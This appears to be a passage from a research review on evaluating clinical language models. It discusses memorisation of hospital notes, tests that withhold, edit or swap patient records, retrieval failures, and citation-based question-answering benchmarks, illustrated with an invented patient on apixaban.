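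In *CGBench* (2025), a benchmark on genetics research, models normally read a paper and classify its evidence about a genetic variant. In one experiment they received only the paper's PubMed ID, and in another only a random number. The results suggested that models could make some of the classifications partly from what they already knew about the variant. A researcher could adapt this method to clinical notes by asking dated questions without the notes, once with the shifted date from the patient's record and once with a date from another patient's. General knowledge would not help a model connect a shifted date to a patient, so a higher score with the correct date would be good evidence of memorisation.

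### Models trained on hospital notes

In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) ran continuation probes on medical models, using the models' training texts. They gave each model the first 50 to 500 tokens of a text and had it write up to 500 more, always choosing the most probable next token. They counted the text as memorised if at least 30 consecutive tokens of the output matched the original.

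One of the models was Me-LLaMA 13B, whose developers had trained Llama 2 further on MIMIC notes and medical literature. Given 50 tokens, it produced a 30-token match for 15.32% of MIMIC-III samples, compared with 0.10% for Llama 2. For a 50-token match, the figures were 5.41% and 0.02%.

This is close to a counterfactual comparison, although the Llama 2 model was smaller, with 7 billion weights. The difference in size can't explain a 150-fold gap. Meditron, a model trained on clinical guidelines and research literature, produced matches for 10.48% of the guidelines with 7 billion weights and 21.78% with 70 billion, so a tenfold increase in size only about doubled the rate.

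A bigger problem is that Me-LLaMA learned one hospital's writing style from the MIMIC notes, so it may be able to continue a standard paragraph from a note it has never seen. The 15.32% therefore reflects both memory of particular notes and familiarity with the hospital's stock phrases.

A second experiment gives some idea of how often matches occur without memorisation. Li, Qian and colleagues trained two models to diagnose patients, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. They ran the continuation probe on both models with these records before and after this training.

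| Model | 30-token matches from a 50-token start: before / after (%) | From a 200-token start: before / after (%) | From a 500-token start: before / after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8 billion | 0.00 / 2.29 | 0.69 / 17.26 | 7.24 / 28.17 |
| Med-Llama-3, 8 billion | 0.00 / 4.63 | 1.03 / 22.27 | 8.82 / 30.52 |

Before this training, the models had almost certainly never seen these private records, yet with a 500-token start they produced 30-token matches for 7% to 9% of them. Hospital notes are repetitive, and a long start gives a model more phrases to copy, so a 30-token match does not prove memorisation, at least when the start is long. After training, the match rate was 21 to 22 percentage points higher, but some of this increase may come from learning the hospital's style. A stricter control would probe the trained models with other records from the same hospital that were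 not used in training.

The trained Llama 3 model also reproduced 3,192 identifiers in its 10,000 outputs: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The researchers used the original records, with identifiers included, and checked each item against the patient's record. A match confirms that the item was correct, but not that the model remembered it. A model can guess an age from a description of the illness. Their example of a name is that of a doctor who signed a report, which may occur in hundreds of records. In a further 200 outputs that resembled the original text, they found 30 identifiers that their software had missed, but 23 of these were the patient's sex. They also found 98 other sensitive details, such as substance abuse and family relationships.

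Stopping the training early did not prevent this. Med-Llama-3's accuracy on new patients peaked in the seventh round of training, but its rate of matches had risen well before then. Over three more rounds, the rate rose from 7.53% to 11.61% while accuracy fell.

### Missing answer options

Li, Qian and colleagues tested models trained on examination questions differently, by removing one answer option from each question and asking the model to supply it. Med-Llama-3, whose training included MedQA, reproduced the missing option exactly for 15.02% of the questions, compared with 6.45% for Llama 3 and 2.80% for the original LLaMA. The original LLaMA's published training data does not include these questions, so its matches must be guesses.

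However, the rate of correct guesses varies between models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B supplied the missing MedQA option 14.15% of the time before the researchers trained it on the questions, and 18.76% afterwards. It may have already seen the questions before this training, or it may just be better than LLaMA at working out what a fourth option would be. Only the 4.6-point increase can be attributed to the new training, and without the earlier score a reader might have mistaken the whole 18.76% for memorisation.

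This probe also found memorisation that exact matching missed. On MedMCQA, Med-Llama-3 reproduced 18.10% of the missing options but produced a 30-token match for only 0.19% of the questions. Similarly, a model may remember that a patient took apixaban without being able to recite the discharge summary, so continuation probes can miss the kind of memory that matters most for answering questions.

### Which models memorise, and what

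The larger version of Meditron produced 30-token matches more often than the smaller one on all four kinds of training text, and it also supplied more of the missing answer options. This contradicts AlMannaa and colleagues' claim that smaller models memorise more. Part of the larger version's lead may come from better prediction, which the comparison with general models cannot rule out because those models had only 7 billion weights. However, better prediction would not make a larger model memorise less.

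Much of the text the models reproduced would not help answer a question about a patient. Li, Qian and colleagues read 800 of the passages in which the smaller Meditron had matched at least 50 tokens. Of the 400 from clinical guidelines, 192 were standard disclaimers, such as a statement that a website is for education only, which the researchers class as uninformative memorisation. Other passages gave drug information (118), advice on patient care (39) or biomedical concepts (28), which they class as beneficial. Their harmful category includes patients' details and recalled answer options.

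When a question is about a specific patient, beneficial memorisation mainly helps the model guess better. Only memorised patient records could supply a fact specific to that patient. Further training doesn't reliably remove memorised text. The researchers trained Meditron on examination questions and compared the model before and after. Of the guideline passages that at least one version could reproduce, both could reproduce between 62% and 87%.

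### Continuation probes of current models

Me-LLaMA's developers say they trained it on MIMIC, but the training data for most leading models is secret. Li, Guo and colleagues, who built the EarlyDx benchmark of emergency diagnoses from MIMIC-IV, therefore tested whether three recent models had memorised radiology reports. They cut each report in the middle of its findings section and asked the model to continue. They then compared the continuation with the real second half and, to control for stock phrases, with a randomly chosen report.

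| Model | Exact ten-token matches: real report / random report (%) | Longest matching run, average: real report / random report (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.2 / 0.0 | 4.2 / 1.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3 / 0.0 | 3.2 / 1.3 |
| Nemotron-550B | 0.0 / 0.0 | 2.9 / 1.6 |

The longest match was 12 tokens, far short of the 30 that the Yale team required. The authors say this isn't enough to establish memorisation, because a standard reporting template could produce a run of that length and they had few samples from the two proprietary models. But they don't rule out earlier exposure, since both models matched the real reports more often than the random ones. They add that training on a text can influence a model's answers even if the model never recites it.

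The random report is a rather weak control. A continuation of the first half of a chest X-ray report has more in common with the real second half than with a report on a head scan, so any competent model should match the real report better. Nemotron did, although it had no ten-token matches. A better control would be another patient's report on the same kind of scan with similar findings.

Li, Guo and colleagues also argue that contamination can't explain how the models ranked on their benchmark, because Nemotron showed no sign of memorisation yet was not the weakest system. However, Nemotron had the lowest main score of the three models in the table. The differences could simply reflect ability, but the ranking doesn't rule out an effect of memorisation. Their observation that models did badly on diagnoses not stated in the record is better evidence against such an effect.

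Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026) used a similar probe in psychiatry in *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models*. They tested four models from OpenAI and Google on 106 case descriptions from a published teaching book. To check for memorisation, they cut each case after its third sentence and again at its midpoint. Each time, they asked the model for the next two or three sentences exactly as in the source, or a plausible continuation if it did not recognise the text.

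No model reproduced a single sentence exactly. Average overlap in wording, on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.11 and 0.15 when measured by ROUGE-L and about 0.01 by BLEU-4. Sarma and colleagues call the result reassuring but accept that the cases may still have been in the training data. They had no random case for comparison, so it's hard to say how much overlap would occur by chance. The book also prints the diagnoses, so a model could have memorised a case's diagnosis without memorising its wording.

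### Searching the training data

When the training data is public, researchers can search it for the notes. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, counted how often clinical abbreviations occur in three large open collections of training text. They wanted to know how models learn the abbreviations, but the counts are also evidence about whether the collections contain MIMIC.

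The abbreviation "AVSS" ("afebrile, vital signs stable") occurs 10,766 times in the MIMIC-IV discharge notes. An estimated 12 documents in the Dolma text collection, and none in C4 or RedPajama, use it in this sense. If all 12 were MIMIC notes, and "AVSS" appeared in them at its usual rate, Dolma would contain roughly 370 of the 331,794 discharge summaries. "HKS", a test of coordination, occurs 6,457 times in the notes but in only one document across the three collections. It is therefore very unlikely that any of the collections contains the MIMIC-IV notes in bulk.

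We can infer little from this about models whose developers do not disclose their training data, including the Qwen2.5 models that AlMannaa and colleagues tested. Those developers may have used other sources, and a credentialed user may have posted notes online after these collections were made.

### Records that were never released

The strongest control is to use records that no model developer has had access to. Without the notes, a model can answer questions about these patients only from general knowledge, clues in the question or luck. Its score without the notes therefore gives a baseline rate of correct guesses, which the MIMIC results lack.

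Researchers could, for example, use EHRNoteQA's method to write multiple-choice questions about private records, then use the score a model gets on them without notes as c in the correction for guessing. This assumes that the two sets of questions are equally easy to guess. Another hospital may treat different diseases or write different kinds of notes, so the best comparison would be with notes from the same hospital written after the model's training ended.

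*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical consultations, shows that comparing released and unreleased cases can expose memorisation. Its creators released 30% of the cases, kept the rest private, and built two systems to exploit the released ones. One had these cases and the experts' recommendations in its prompt, and the other was a small model fine-tuned to memorise them. Both systems scored almost perfectly on the released cases, and their scores on the private cases were clearly different from those.

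The test without notes needs a similar check. Me-LLaMA would be a good model to use because its training included MIMIC-IV notes. A researcher could test it on the EHRNoteQA questions without notes and compare its score with that of the Llama 2 model of the same size. If Me-LLaMA did no better, the test would have failed to detect memorisation in a model trained on the notes. If it did better, the researcher would still have to rule out its extra medical knowledge as the cause, for example by repeating the comparison on private records.

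Two studies from 2026 provide suitable records for such tests. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) introduces BRIE, a benchmark of 508 questions that a language model wrote from notes at Stanford's hospitals and clinicians checked. Because Stanford also uses these notes to develop AI models, the researchers chose patients whose notes were set aside for testing. The researchers are releasing the benchmark with the de-identified notes, so future models may train on them.

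They also generated 1,000 new questions from 2026 admissions, without having clinicians filter them. With notes supplied, Qwen 3.5 27B gave 73% of the expected facts on the original set and 70% on the new one. This suggests that the two sets are about equally difficult, which makes the new one a useful control. The difference doesn't measure memorisation, because the model had notes to read in both cases. If a later model without notes did much better on the original set than on an unreleased one, it had probably memorised some of the released notes.

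Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, tested models on the records of 183 patients examined or treated for breast cancer. With the whole record in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B answered 95.3% of 1,664 questions correctly. Memorisation of the records can hardly explain this result, because privacy rules prevent their release and the researchers ran all models on an offline computer.

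The models may have guessed some answers correctly, because the prompt listed the possible answers and some questions may have a usual one. For example, their accuracy on whether a patient had received drug treatment before surgery ranged from 4.7% to 98.7%, as one would expect if nearly all patients had the same answer and some models consistently gave the other. A simple program that chose the possible answer appearing most often in the record got 45.4% of all questions right, but it also had the record. The researchers could measure the guesswork by running the same prompts without the records.

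## Changing the text instead of removing it

Removing a note shows what a model answers without it, but not what the model does when given a note that contradicts that answer. A model that scores well without notes may ignore them when it has them, or it may follow them every time.

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2026) tested models on yes/no health questions, such as whether coffee can help with weight loss. Each of its 920 instances had one document with the correct answer and one with the opposite answer. Without a document, GPT-4.1-mini got 80.2% right and GPT-4o 77.5%. With only the incorrect document, GPT-4.1-mini fell to 42.3% and GPT-4o to 64.5%. Their similar scores without a document did not show that GPT-4.1-mini would defer to a wrong document much more often than GPT-4o.

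The instructions were to answer from the document, so a model that repeated a wrong document was following them. It is also hard to tell which part of a document changed an answer, because the two documents in a pair average over 2,000 words and differ in far more than their conclusion.

### Editing one fact

Researchers can make a cleaner comparison by changing one fact in a document and keeping the rest. They ask the same question about both versions and count how often the answer changes to match the edit. The edited version is called a counterfactual text.

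A researcher could change "apixaban" to "warfarin" in the pneumonia summary for the invented woman with atrial fibrillation, then ask the model again which blood thinner she went home on. If the model now answers "warfarin", it followed the note, but if it still answers "apixaban", the word came from somewhere else.

The usual measure is the flip rate:

flip rate = (questions whose answer differs between the two versions) / (questions asked about both versions)

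When a question has only two possible answers, a model that changes its answer must switch to the edited fact. With more possible answers, it might switch from apixaban to dabigatran, which neither version of the note mentions, and this would still count as a flip. Reporting how many answers match the edit, how many keep the original fact and how many do neither is therefore more informative than counting flips. A model that samples its words may also change its answer by chance, so the researcher should ask about the unedited note twice to see how often this happens.

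The edit has to be plausible. If the summary said that the woman went home on penicillin for her atrial fibrillation, a model might reasonably treat this as a typing error. The new fact should also be less common than the old one. If the note listed warfarin and the researcher changed it to apixaban, a model that always guesses apixaban would match the edited note without reading it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a test in which the models themselves edited examination cases so that a different answer became correct. An edit counted as valid only if it changed the answer to the chosen target and was plausible and limited in scope.

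The researcher also has to change the fact everywhere it appears. Otherwise, a model that answers "apixaban" may have read it in the woman's head scan report or ulcer summary. Details that depend on the drug must change as well. "5 mg twice a day" is a normal dose of apixaban but an odd one for warfarin, which people usually take once a day. Warfarin also requires regular blood tests.

Software can only partly check such edits. *DeVisE* (2025) produced 166,731 edited versions of admission notes, changing the patient's age, gender, ethnicity or one vital sign at a time. It used a file-comparison program to confirm that nothing else had changed. But such a program can't detect text that should also have changed. If an edit raises the heart rate to 150, the note may still describe a normal pulse two paragraphs later.

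Editing can also be a better test of memorisation than withholding. An edited note keeps nearly all of the original wording, which should help a model that has memorised the note to recall it, whereas a question without notes rarely identifies the patient. If a researcher replaces a very unusual laboratory value with a different one and the model still gives the original, it is very unlikely to have guessed it. However, a model that gives the new value may also have memorised the note and used the value in the prompt instead.

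### Reversing the results of cancer trials

Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026) combined withholding and editing in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*. They used 250 randomised cancer trials published in seven major medical journals between 2005 and 2023. Each trial compared two groups of patients and had one primary endpoint, the outcome the investigators had chosen for judging the treatment. Two of the researchers had already labelled each trial positive if it met this endpoint and negative if it didn't. There were 146 positive trials, so a program that always answers "positive" would be right 58.4% of the time.

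Three commercial models had to answer "POSITIVE" or "NEGATIVE" for each trial. They received the title and abstract, the title alone, or only the article's DOI, a string that identifies a publication. For a fourth condition, the researchers edited the abstracts to report the opposite outcome. This required changing the results and conclusions of all 250 abstracts, but only 13 titles and 4 methods sections. The fifth condition added the original DOI to the edited text, in case it reminded the model of the real trial. In the last two conditions, an answer counted as correct if it matched the reversed outcome.

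| Input | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Title only | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| DOI only | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Outcome reversed | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Outcome reversed, original DOI added | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Gemini's results show why withholding isn't enough. When the abstract reported the opposite outcome, Gemini gave the opposite answer for nearly every trial, so it was following the abstract. Yet removing the abstract lowered its accuracy by only 8 points, from 0.96 to 0.88, because it could often work out the result from the title. On its own, that small drop might suggest that Gemini hardly needed the abstract. The accuracies imply that at least about 93% of answers flipped for each of the three models, since an answer can fail to flip only if the model was wrong about one of the two versions.

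The high scores with only the title are harder to explain. Only 13 titles needed editing, so few can have stated the result. A model that got those 13 right and answered "positive" for all the others would score about 0.61. The models may have recognised well-known trials, whose abstracts are public. They may also have used the fact that a drug named in the title later became standard treatment, or guessed from the kind of treatment and disease.

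With only the DOI, the scores look close to the 58.4% baseline, and only GPT-5.2's 95% confidence interval (61% to 73%) lies entirely above it. This comparison understates how much the models got from the DOI, because none of them always gave the more common answer. GPT-5.2 answered "positive" for 76% of the positive trials and 45% of the negative ones. The rates were 55% and 25% for Gemini, and 63% and 37% for Claude. If the DOI had been useless, each model's two rates would have been about equal, and gaps this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

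That still doesn't prove that the models remembered individual trials. A DOI can reveal the publisher, the journal and sometimes the year, and some journals may publish a larger share of positive trials than others. Windisch and colleagues suggest swapping DOIs between trials or inventing DOIs with the same publisher code and year. If invented DOIs produced the same pattern of answers as the real ones, the models would not have been recalling the trials.

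Adding the original DOI to the edited text lowered accuracy by about one percentage point for Gemini and Claude, or two to three trials. Windisch and colleagues interpret this as a sign that an identifier can occasionally compete with the text in determining the answer. The drop could also be ordinary variation between runs, because the study used the models' default settings without a fixed random seed.

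Most of Claude's errors on the edited abstracts were on negative trials rewritten as positive. It missed about 8 of these 104 trials, compared with one or two of the 146 positive trials rewritten as negative. Claude may have remembered that the treatments had failed, or it may have been misled by mixed results in the edited abstracts. The researchers left secondary outcomes unchanged where they could, so some abstracts may have reported success on the primary outcome but little benefit on the others.

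These results are good evidence that current models follow a clear statement in a short text, even when it contradicts the published result. Patient records are a harder test. The models had only two answers to choose from, and an abstract usually states its main outcome explicitly, often twice. In a hospital record, the deciding fact may appear once in a hundred pages, or the reader may have to infer it from several notes.

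### When the answer has to be inferred

Models followed edits much less reliably when they had to work out a diagnosis from the changed text. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) created 5,383 pairs of synthetic patient cases covering 49 diseases. The first case in each pair is a patient's account of an illness. To make the second, a language model replaced the details that distinguish the correct diagnosis from a similar disease, so that the similar disease became the right answer. The rest of the account stayed the same.

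The researchers then took the pairs where a model had diagnosed the first version correctly and measured how often it repeated that diagnosis for the second. The table also shows how often the model switched to the new diagnosis, a rate calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | First version correct (%) | Switched to the new diagnosis (%) | Kept the old diagnosis (%) | Gave another diagnosis (%) |
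|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54 | 29 | 52 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 | 20 | 61 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42 | 29 | 43 | 28 |

The last three columns are percentages of the pairs whose first version the model answered correctly. GPT-5 had a flip rate of 48% on these pairs but followed the edit in only 29% of them.

Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to the Einstellung effect, a psychology term for sticking with a familiar solution when the problem calls for another. They report that in over 35% of GPT-5's errors, the model ignored the deciding symptoms completely. In the other errors, it mentioned them but reasoned too little about them or explained them away.

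Some of these errors may instead come from difficult judgments. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose cases in which the two diseases were almost equally likely, and the edited account still contains many details that fit the old diagnosis. The models also got only about half of the unedited cases right, so the task was already hard. However, four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and found that 96.1% met their criteria, which included a plausible case and an appropriate diagnosis. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also two of the three models that screened the pairs, and a pair needed two votes to stay in the set, so at least one of them must have judged, for every pair, that the edited case pointed to the new diagnosis. Recognising that evidence when asked about it seems easier than finding it unprompted.

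The patients are synthetic, so the models are unlikely to have been recalling a particular record. They more probably relied on general knowledge of which illness usually goes with such symptoms. Similarly, a model that reliably copies "warfarin" from the woman's edited medication list might still recommend apixaban if the edit gave her a mechanical heart valve, even though the valve rules out apixaban.

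### False statements that models accepted

A model can also follow a text too readily. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) began with 203 questions that compare a treatment with an alternative, each with reports of the relevant clinical trials. They replaced the treatment's name throughout the question and reports with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a dangerous substance such as mustard gas. This gave 809 altered questions. They gave nine models four possible answers: the outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment, or it was uncertain.

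The models mostly answered as if the treatment were real. Even when the prompt encouraged skepticism, the share of "uncertain" answers rose by less than 13 percentage points on average for every model. None refused to answer. One model reasoned that "SIM card" might refer to some flat, possibly absorbable material. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medically trained model which AlMannaa and colleagues tested, was no more skeptical than the others.

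Without the trial reports, the models chose "uncertain" more often, so they had evidently learned to some extent that these treatments were implausible. A test that only withheld the reports would have made the models look more cautious than they were when given the reports.

Some of the answers are defensible. The questions ask what the outcome is "given these studies", and a literal reader could report what the studies found without endorsing mustard gas. A made-up name could also belong to a new drug. Mo and colleagues are concerned that the models treated a toxic substance much like an unfamiliar drug name and rarely added a warning. They don't say that models should always reject surprising evidence.

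False details in patient descriptions have a similar effect. *Multi model assurance analysis* (2025) used 300 simulated cases, each with one invented detail. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives the example of "serum neurostatin", a blood test that does not exist. Six chatbots produced false information in response to these details at rates of 50% to 82%. Errors fell significantly when the researchers added one line to the prompt warning that some of the information might be inaccurate, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation*. The invented details were in the case description, which a model has little reason to treat as false. But real notes also contain errors, many copied from older notes.

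Whether following the text counts as a success depends on the question. Windisch and colleagues gave credit for following an edited abstract, while Zhang and colleagues counted following a wrong document as an error. If a doctor asks which drug the woman went home on, the model should report what the record says, even if the drug was a poor choice. If the doctor asks whether the drug is safe for her, the model should use its medical knowledge too. Tests with edited notes could therefore score separately whether the answer reports the edited fact correctly and whether it points out that something looks wrong.

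### Comparing the three changes

Researchers can also swap in another patient's notes, which earlier served as a control for guessing. Because the substitute record is real, they don't have to write a plausible edit or look for leftover copies of the old fact. But the other patient must be similar enough for the question to make sense. For the question about the woman's blood thinner, that means someone with atrial fibrillation who went home on a different drug after pneumonia.

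| Change to the prompt | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding the notes | How well the model does from memory, medical knowledge, clues in the question and luck combined | Whether the model follows the notes when it has them |
| Editing one fact | Whether the answer depends on that fact, and what the model does when the text contradicts its expectations | Whether a model that follows the edit has also memorised the original |
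| Swapping in another patient's notes | Whether the answer depends on whose record is in the prompt | Which fact in the record made the difference, and why a model declined if it did |

The results are most useful when researchers make all three changes for the same question. Suppose a model answers "apixaban" without notes, "warfarin" when the woman's edited record says warfarin, and "dabigatran" when given the record of a patient who took dabigatran. It could have guessed the original answer, but it uses the record when it has one. If it answers "apixaban" all three times, it is not using the record for this question. If it declines to answer without notes, answers "dabigatran" from the other patient's record and still says "apixaban" after the edit, something in the woman's own record is probably producing the old answer. The researcher should then search her notes for any mention of apixaban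 that the edit missed before concluding that the model has memorised them.

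## What these tests tell those who would rely on a clinical system

When a doctor in a hospital types a question, software selects some of the patient's notes and she sees one answer, whereas the tests compare answers under four conditions. That answer may mislead her because the model didn't receive the necessary note, because the patient is an exception to the usual pattern, or because the record doesn't contain the answer.

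### When the search misses the needed note

Many records are too long to give to a model whole. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation vs. Long-Context Input for Clinical Reasoning over EHRs*, Myers, Dligach and colleagues (2025) studied hospital stays of at least a week in one US hospital system. The stays averaged 110 to 145 notes, depending on the task. The longest ran to 1.4 million tokens, but the models they tested could take in only 128,000.

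The usual solution is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software splits the notes into short passages and ranks them by how well they match the question. A keyword search looks for shared words and gives rare words more weight. An embedding search uses a language model to turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers, then picks the passages with the numbers closest to the question's. The software then adds the few best matches to the prompt. AlMannaa and colleagues used both kinds of search, merged the results and had another model rerank them.

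When the search misses the right passage, the prompt still contains several passages about the right patient. The model is then in something like the "other notes only" condition, but the doctor doesn't know this. The passages may also be more misleading than in the experiment, because the software chose them for their resemblance to the question.

Suppose the doctor asks which blood thinner the invented woman takes for her atrial fibrillation. The search finds the medication list from her pneumonia, which contains both "apixaban" and "atrial fibrillation", but misses the later summary, where a colleague wrote "AC held 2/2 GIB", shorthand for stopping anticoagulation because of gastrointestinal bleeding. The model answers "apixaban". That answer matches the list it was given, but a doctor who relies on it may restart a drug that could make her bleed again.

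The most direct test of this danger is to withhold the relevant notes and count how often the model still gives a definite answer. A model that still answers when a researcher removes the note will probably also answer when a search fails to find it.

### A German test of retrieval

*Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* (Vach, Gliem and colleagues, 2025) measured how much retrieval helps and how often it fails. The researchers split two German medical guidelines, one on narrowed neck arteries and one on acute stroke, into 770 passages. For each of 85 questions, an embedding search passed the five best matches to the model. A neuroradiologist and a neurologist graded the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

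GPT-4o-mini also answered the questions without the guidelines. It got 20.0% right that way and 57.6% with retrieval, a gain of 38 points.

| GPT-4o-mini, 85 questions | Correct | Inaccurate | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the guideline text | 17 | 40 | 28 |
| With retrieval | 49 | 23 | 13 |

The guidelines are public, so the model may well have seen them in training, but it evidently couldn't reproduce most of what the questions required. For a hospital, the 13 wrong answers that remained matter as much as the gain. Vach and colleagues traced 10 of them to retrieval. In the other three, the model had adequate passages but reasoned about them incorrectly. Across all four models they tested, retrieval accounted for 40 of 50 wrong answers. Some of the retrieved passages concerned the wrong procedure, such as a stent instead of surgery to clear the artery. In other cases the software had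 garbled a table, or the information was spread across several passages.

Correcting all ten of GPT-4o-mini's retrieval errors would have raised its score to 69%, or higher if better retrieval had also improved some of the inaccurate answers. Newer models read better than GPT-4o-mini, but they still can't use a passage that the search didn't supply.

The study doesn't show how a model behaves when the search fails, because Vach and colleagues looked for causes only in the wrong answers. The search may have also failed on questions the model answered correctly from general knowledge. Since "wrong" included replies that didn't address the question, some of the 40 may have been refusals. To find out, one would have to sort all 85 questions by whether the search found the needed passage, then count correct answers, errors and refusals in each group.

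Vach and colleagues tested the search by itself. A language model wrote 384 questions, each from one passage, and the researchers checked whether the search returned that passage in its top five results. The embedding search from the main experiment found it 74.7% of the time and a keyword search found it 82.0% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. A question written from a passage tends to repeat its words, which probably favours the keyword search, and doctors' questions may be harder to match to the right passage.

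### Which questions suffer from selection

A system can also save space by supplying only the most recent notes. This worked badly when Myers and colleagues asked for a list of all the scans during a stay, since most scans were in older notes. Sixty short passages from a search did several times better than the same amount of recent text, and came within 2 to 6 points of the longest input. But for listing the patient's main diagnoses, searching did slightly worse than taking the latest notes, which presumably repeat the diagnoses that still matter.

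AlMannaa and colleagues compared searching the record with supplying all of it, using 185 EHRNoteQA questions about long records. A language model sorted the questions by type, and the researchers combined three scores to decide which method gave the better answer. On 47 questions about matters such as discharge instructions or mental state, searching gave the better answer 62% of the time and the full record 28%. On 41 questions about changes over time, the full record did better, by 54% to 37%. The groups are small, but the second result makes sense, because passages retrieved from a long record can easily omit the event that caused the change. The question about the woman's current blood thinner is also about a change over time.

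A single average for "accuracy with retrieval" can therefore hide a weakness on the questions where an outdated answer does most harm.

### When the patient is an exception

Even with the right note in the prompt, a model may give the answer that fits most patients. It might report that a woman with atrial fibrillation went home on a blood thinner, as most such patients do, even though her doctors had stopped it. Such an error is hard to catch because the answer looks plausible.

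Something similar happened in the ArchEHR-QA 2026 shared task, a competition in which systems answer patients' questions from excerpts of hospital notes. In *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, Jonker, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) report that, in a case about the treatment of a deep vein thrombosis, their system ignored the note's account of the treatment and wrote about alcohol and Coumadin, a brand of warfarin. Drinking is a standard topic in advice about warfarin, but the patient's question wasn't about it.

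Editing the notes tests for this danger. Models have reliably followed edits that state a new fact outright, but they have been much less reliable when an edit requires them to infer a new diagnosis. A hospital should therefore want results for both kinds of edit.

An evaluator can also score the exceptions separately. If 65 of 100 patients with atrial fibrillation take apixaban and a system answers correctly for 90 of the 100, it may be right about all 65 but only 25 of the other 35. Its accuracy would then be 71% on those 35, the patients for whom the doctor most needs the record.

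### When the record is silent

If the record doesn't contain the answer, a plausible invented one is dangerous. In another case that Jonker and colleagues describe, the system correctly identified a patient's cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver. It then added two conditions that the note did not support: portal gastropathy, which affects the stomach lining, and Budd-Chiari syndrome, a blockage of the veins that drain the liver. Both are associated with liver disease, so a patient reading the answer would have no reason to doubt them.

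The opposite error is to report that information is missing from the record when it is there. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025) gives an example in which a model replied that there was no specific order for taking the prescribed medications, although the note contained instructions for gradually reducing the dose of dexamethasone, a steroid. Stopping steroids abruptly can be dangerous, so this error could do as much harm as an invented fact.

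A test of whether a system declines to answer when the record lacks the information needs both answerable and unanswerable questions. Without unanswerable questions the test can't detect invented answers, and without answerable ones a system that always declined would score perfectly. Only four of the 185 questions in AlMannaa and colleagues' comparison of methods concerned absent information, so it provides little evidence about invented answers. On ClinTraceBench's unanswerable questions, the four models abstained only 76% of the time, even with the full dialogue.

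### Requiring answers to cite the record

One safeguard is to make the system cite the sentences that support its answer, so that the reader can check them. Soni and Demner-Fushman built ArchEHR-QA to test this. They took questions that people had posted on a public health forum about a recent hospital stay, and matched each to a MIMIC discharge summary describing a similar case. Where necessary, they changed small details in the question, such as "mother" to "father", but they never changed the note.

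The original set has 134 cases, each with a numbered excerpt from the note that averages about 26 sentences. Annotators marked each sentence as essential to the answer, supplementary or not relevant. On average, fewer than seven sentences per case were essential. Clinicians wrote reference answers of about 75 words with citations.

The main citation score is again F1. Here, precision is the share of cited sentences that are essential, and recall is the share of essential sentences that the system cited. A second score averages six measures of how closely the answer resembles the clinician's. On 100 test cases, Llama 4, the best of three open models, reached a citation F1 of 51.8%, with 56.9% precision and 47.6% recall. It left more than half of the essential sentences uncited, although the whole excerpt would fit on a page. Its overall score, the average of the citation and similarity scores,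 was 42.3%.

All three models got their best overall scores when they wrote the answer first and added citations afterwards. They did worst when software first selected the sentences most similar to the question and showed the model only those. With that method, Llama 4's recall was 32.8%. The search failed here too, even though the text had only 26 sentences.

The 2026 edition of the task has 167 cases, according to *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), and scores four steps separately. Jonker and colleagues report these results:

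| Step | Score | Best system | Median system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the patient's question in at most 15 words | Similarity to clinician's version | 31.2 | 25.6 |
| Find the essential sentences | F1 | 63.7 | 59.8 |
| Write an answer of at most 75 words | Similarity to clinician's answer | 36.3 | 32.9 |
| Match the sentences of a given answer to the note | F1 | 81.5 | 77.5 |

The scores of 63.7 and 51.8 come from different cases, and systems now only have to find the sentences, not cite them in an answer, so the higher score may not mean that systems have improved. A good answer in different words can get a low similarity score, so these scores are not percentages of correct answers.

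Systems designed not to miss evidence can still miss it. In *HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, Hosen, Hussein and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate every sentence from 1 to 5 and chose to include too many sentences rather than too few, but the system missed 38% of the essential ones. They sensibly kept the full note in the prompt when the model wrote its answer. But if the rating step failed, the software selected the first three sentences of the note, and a user would want to know when that had happened.

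### Why a correct citation is not proof

The 2026 matching step shows most clearly that a correct citation doesn't prove an answer came from the record. In that step, systems receive an answer that someone else has already written and link each of its sentences to the note (*UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, 2026). They do this rather well. A program can therefore attach correct citations to text it didn't write, and it could do the same for an answer that a model had guessed.

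If the model guesses "apixaban" for the woman and a second step finds the drug in her medication list, the citation is correct and the answer is supported, even though the model did not derive the answer from the list. This differs from the problem Kim and colleagues found, in which many correct answers had the wrong source.

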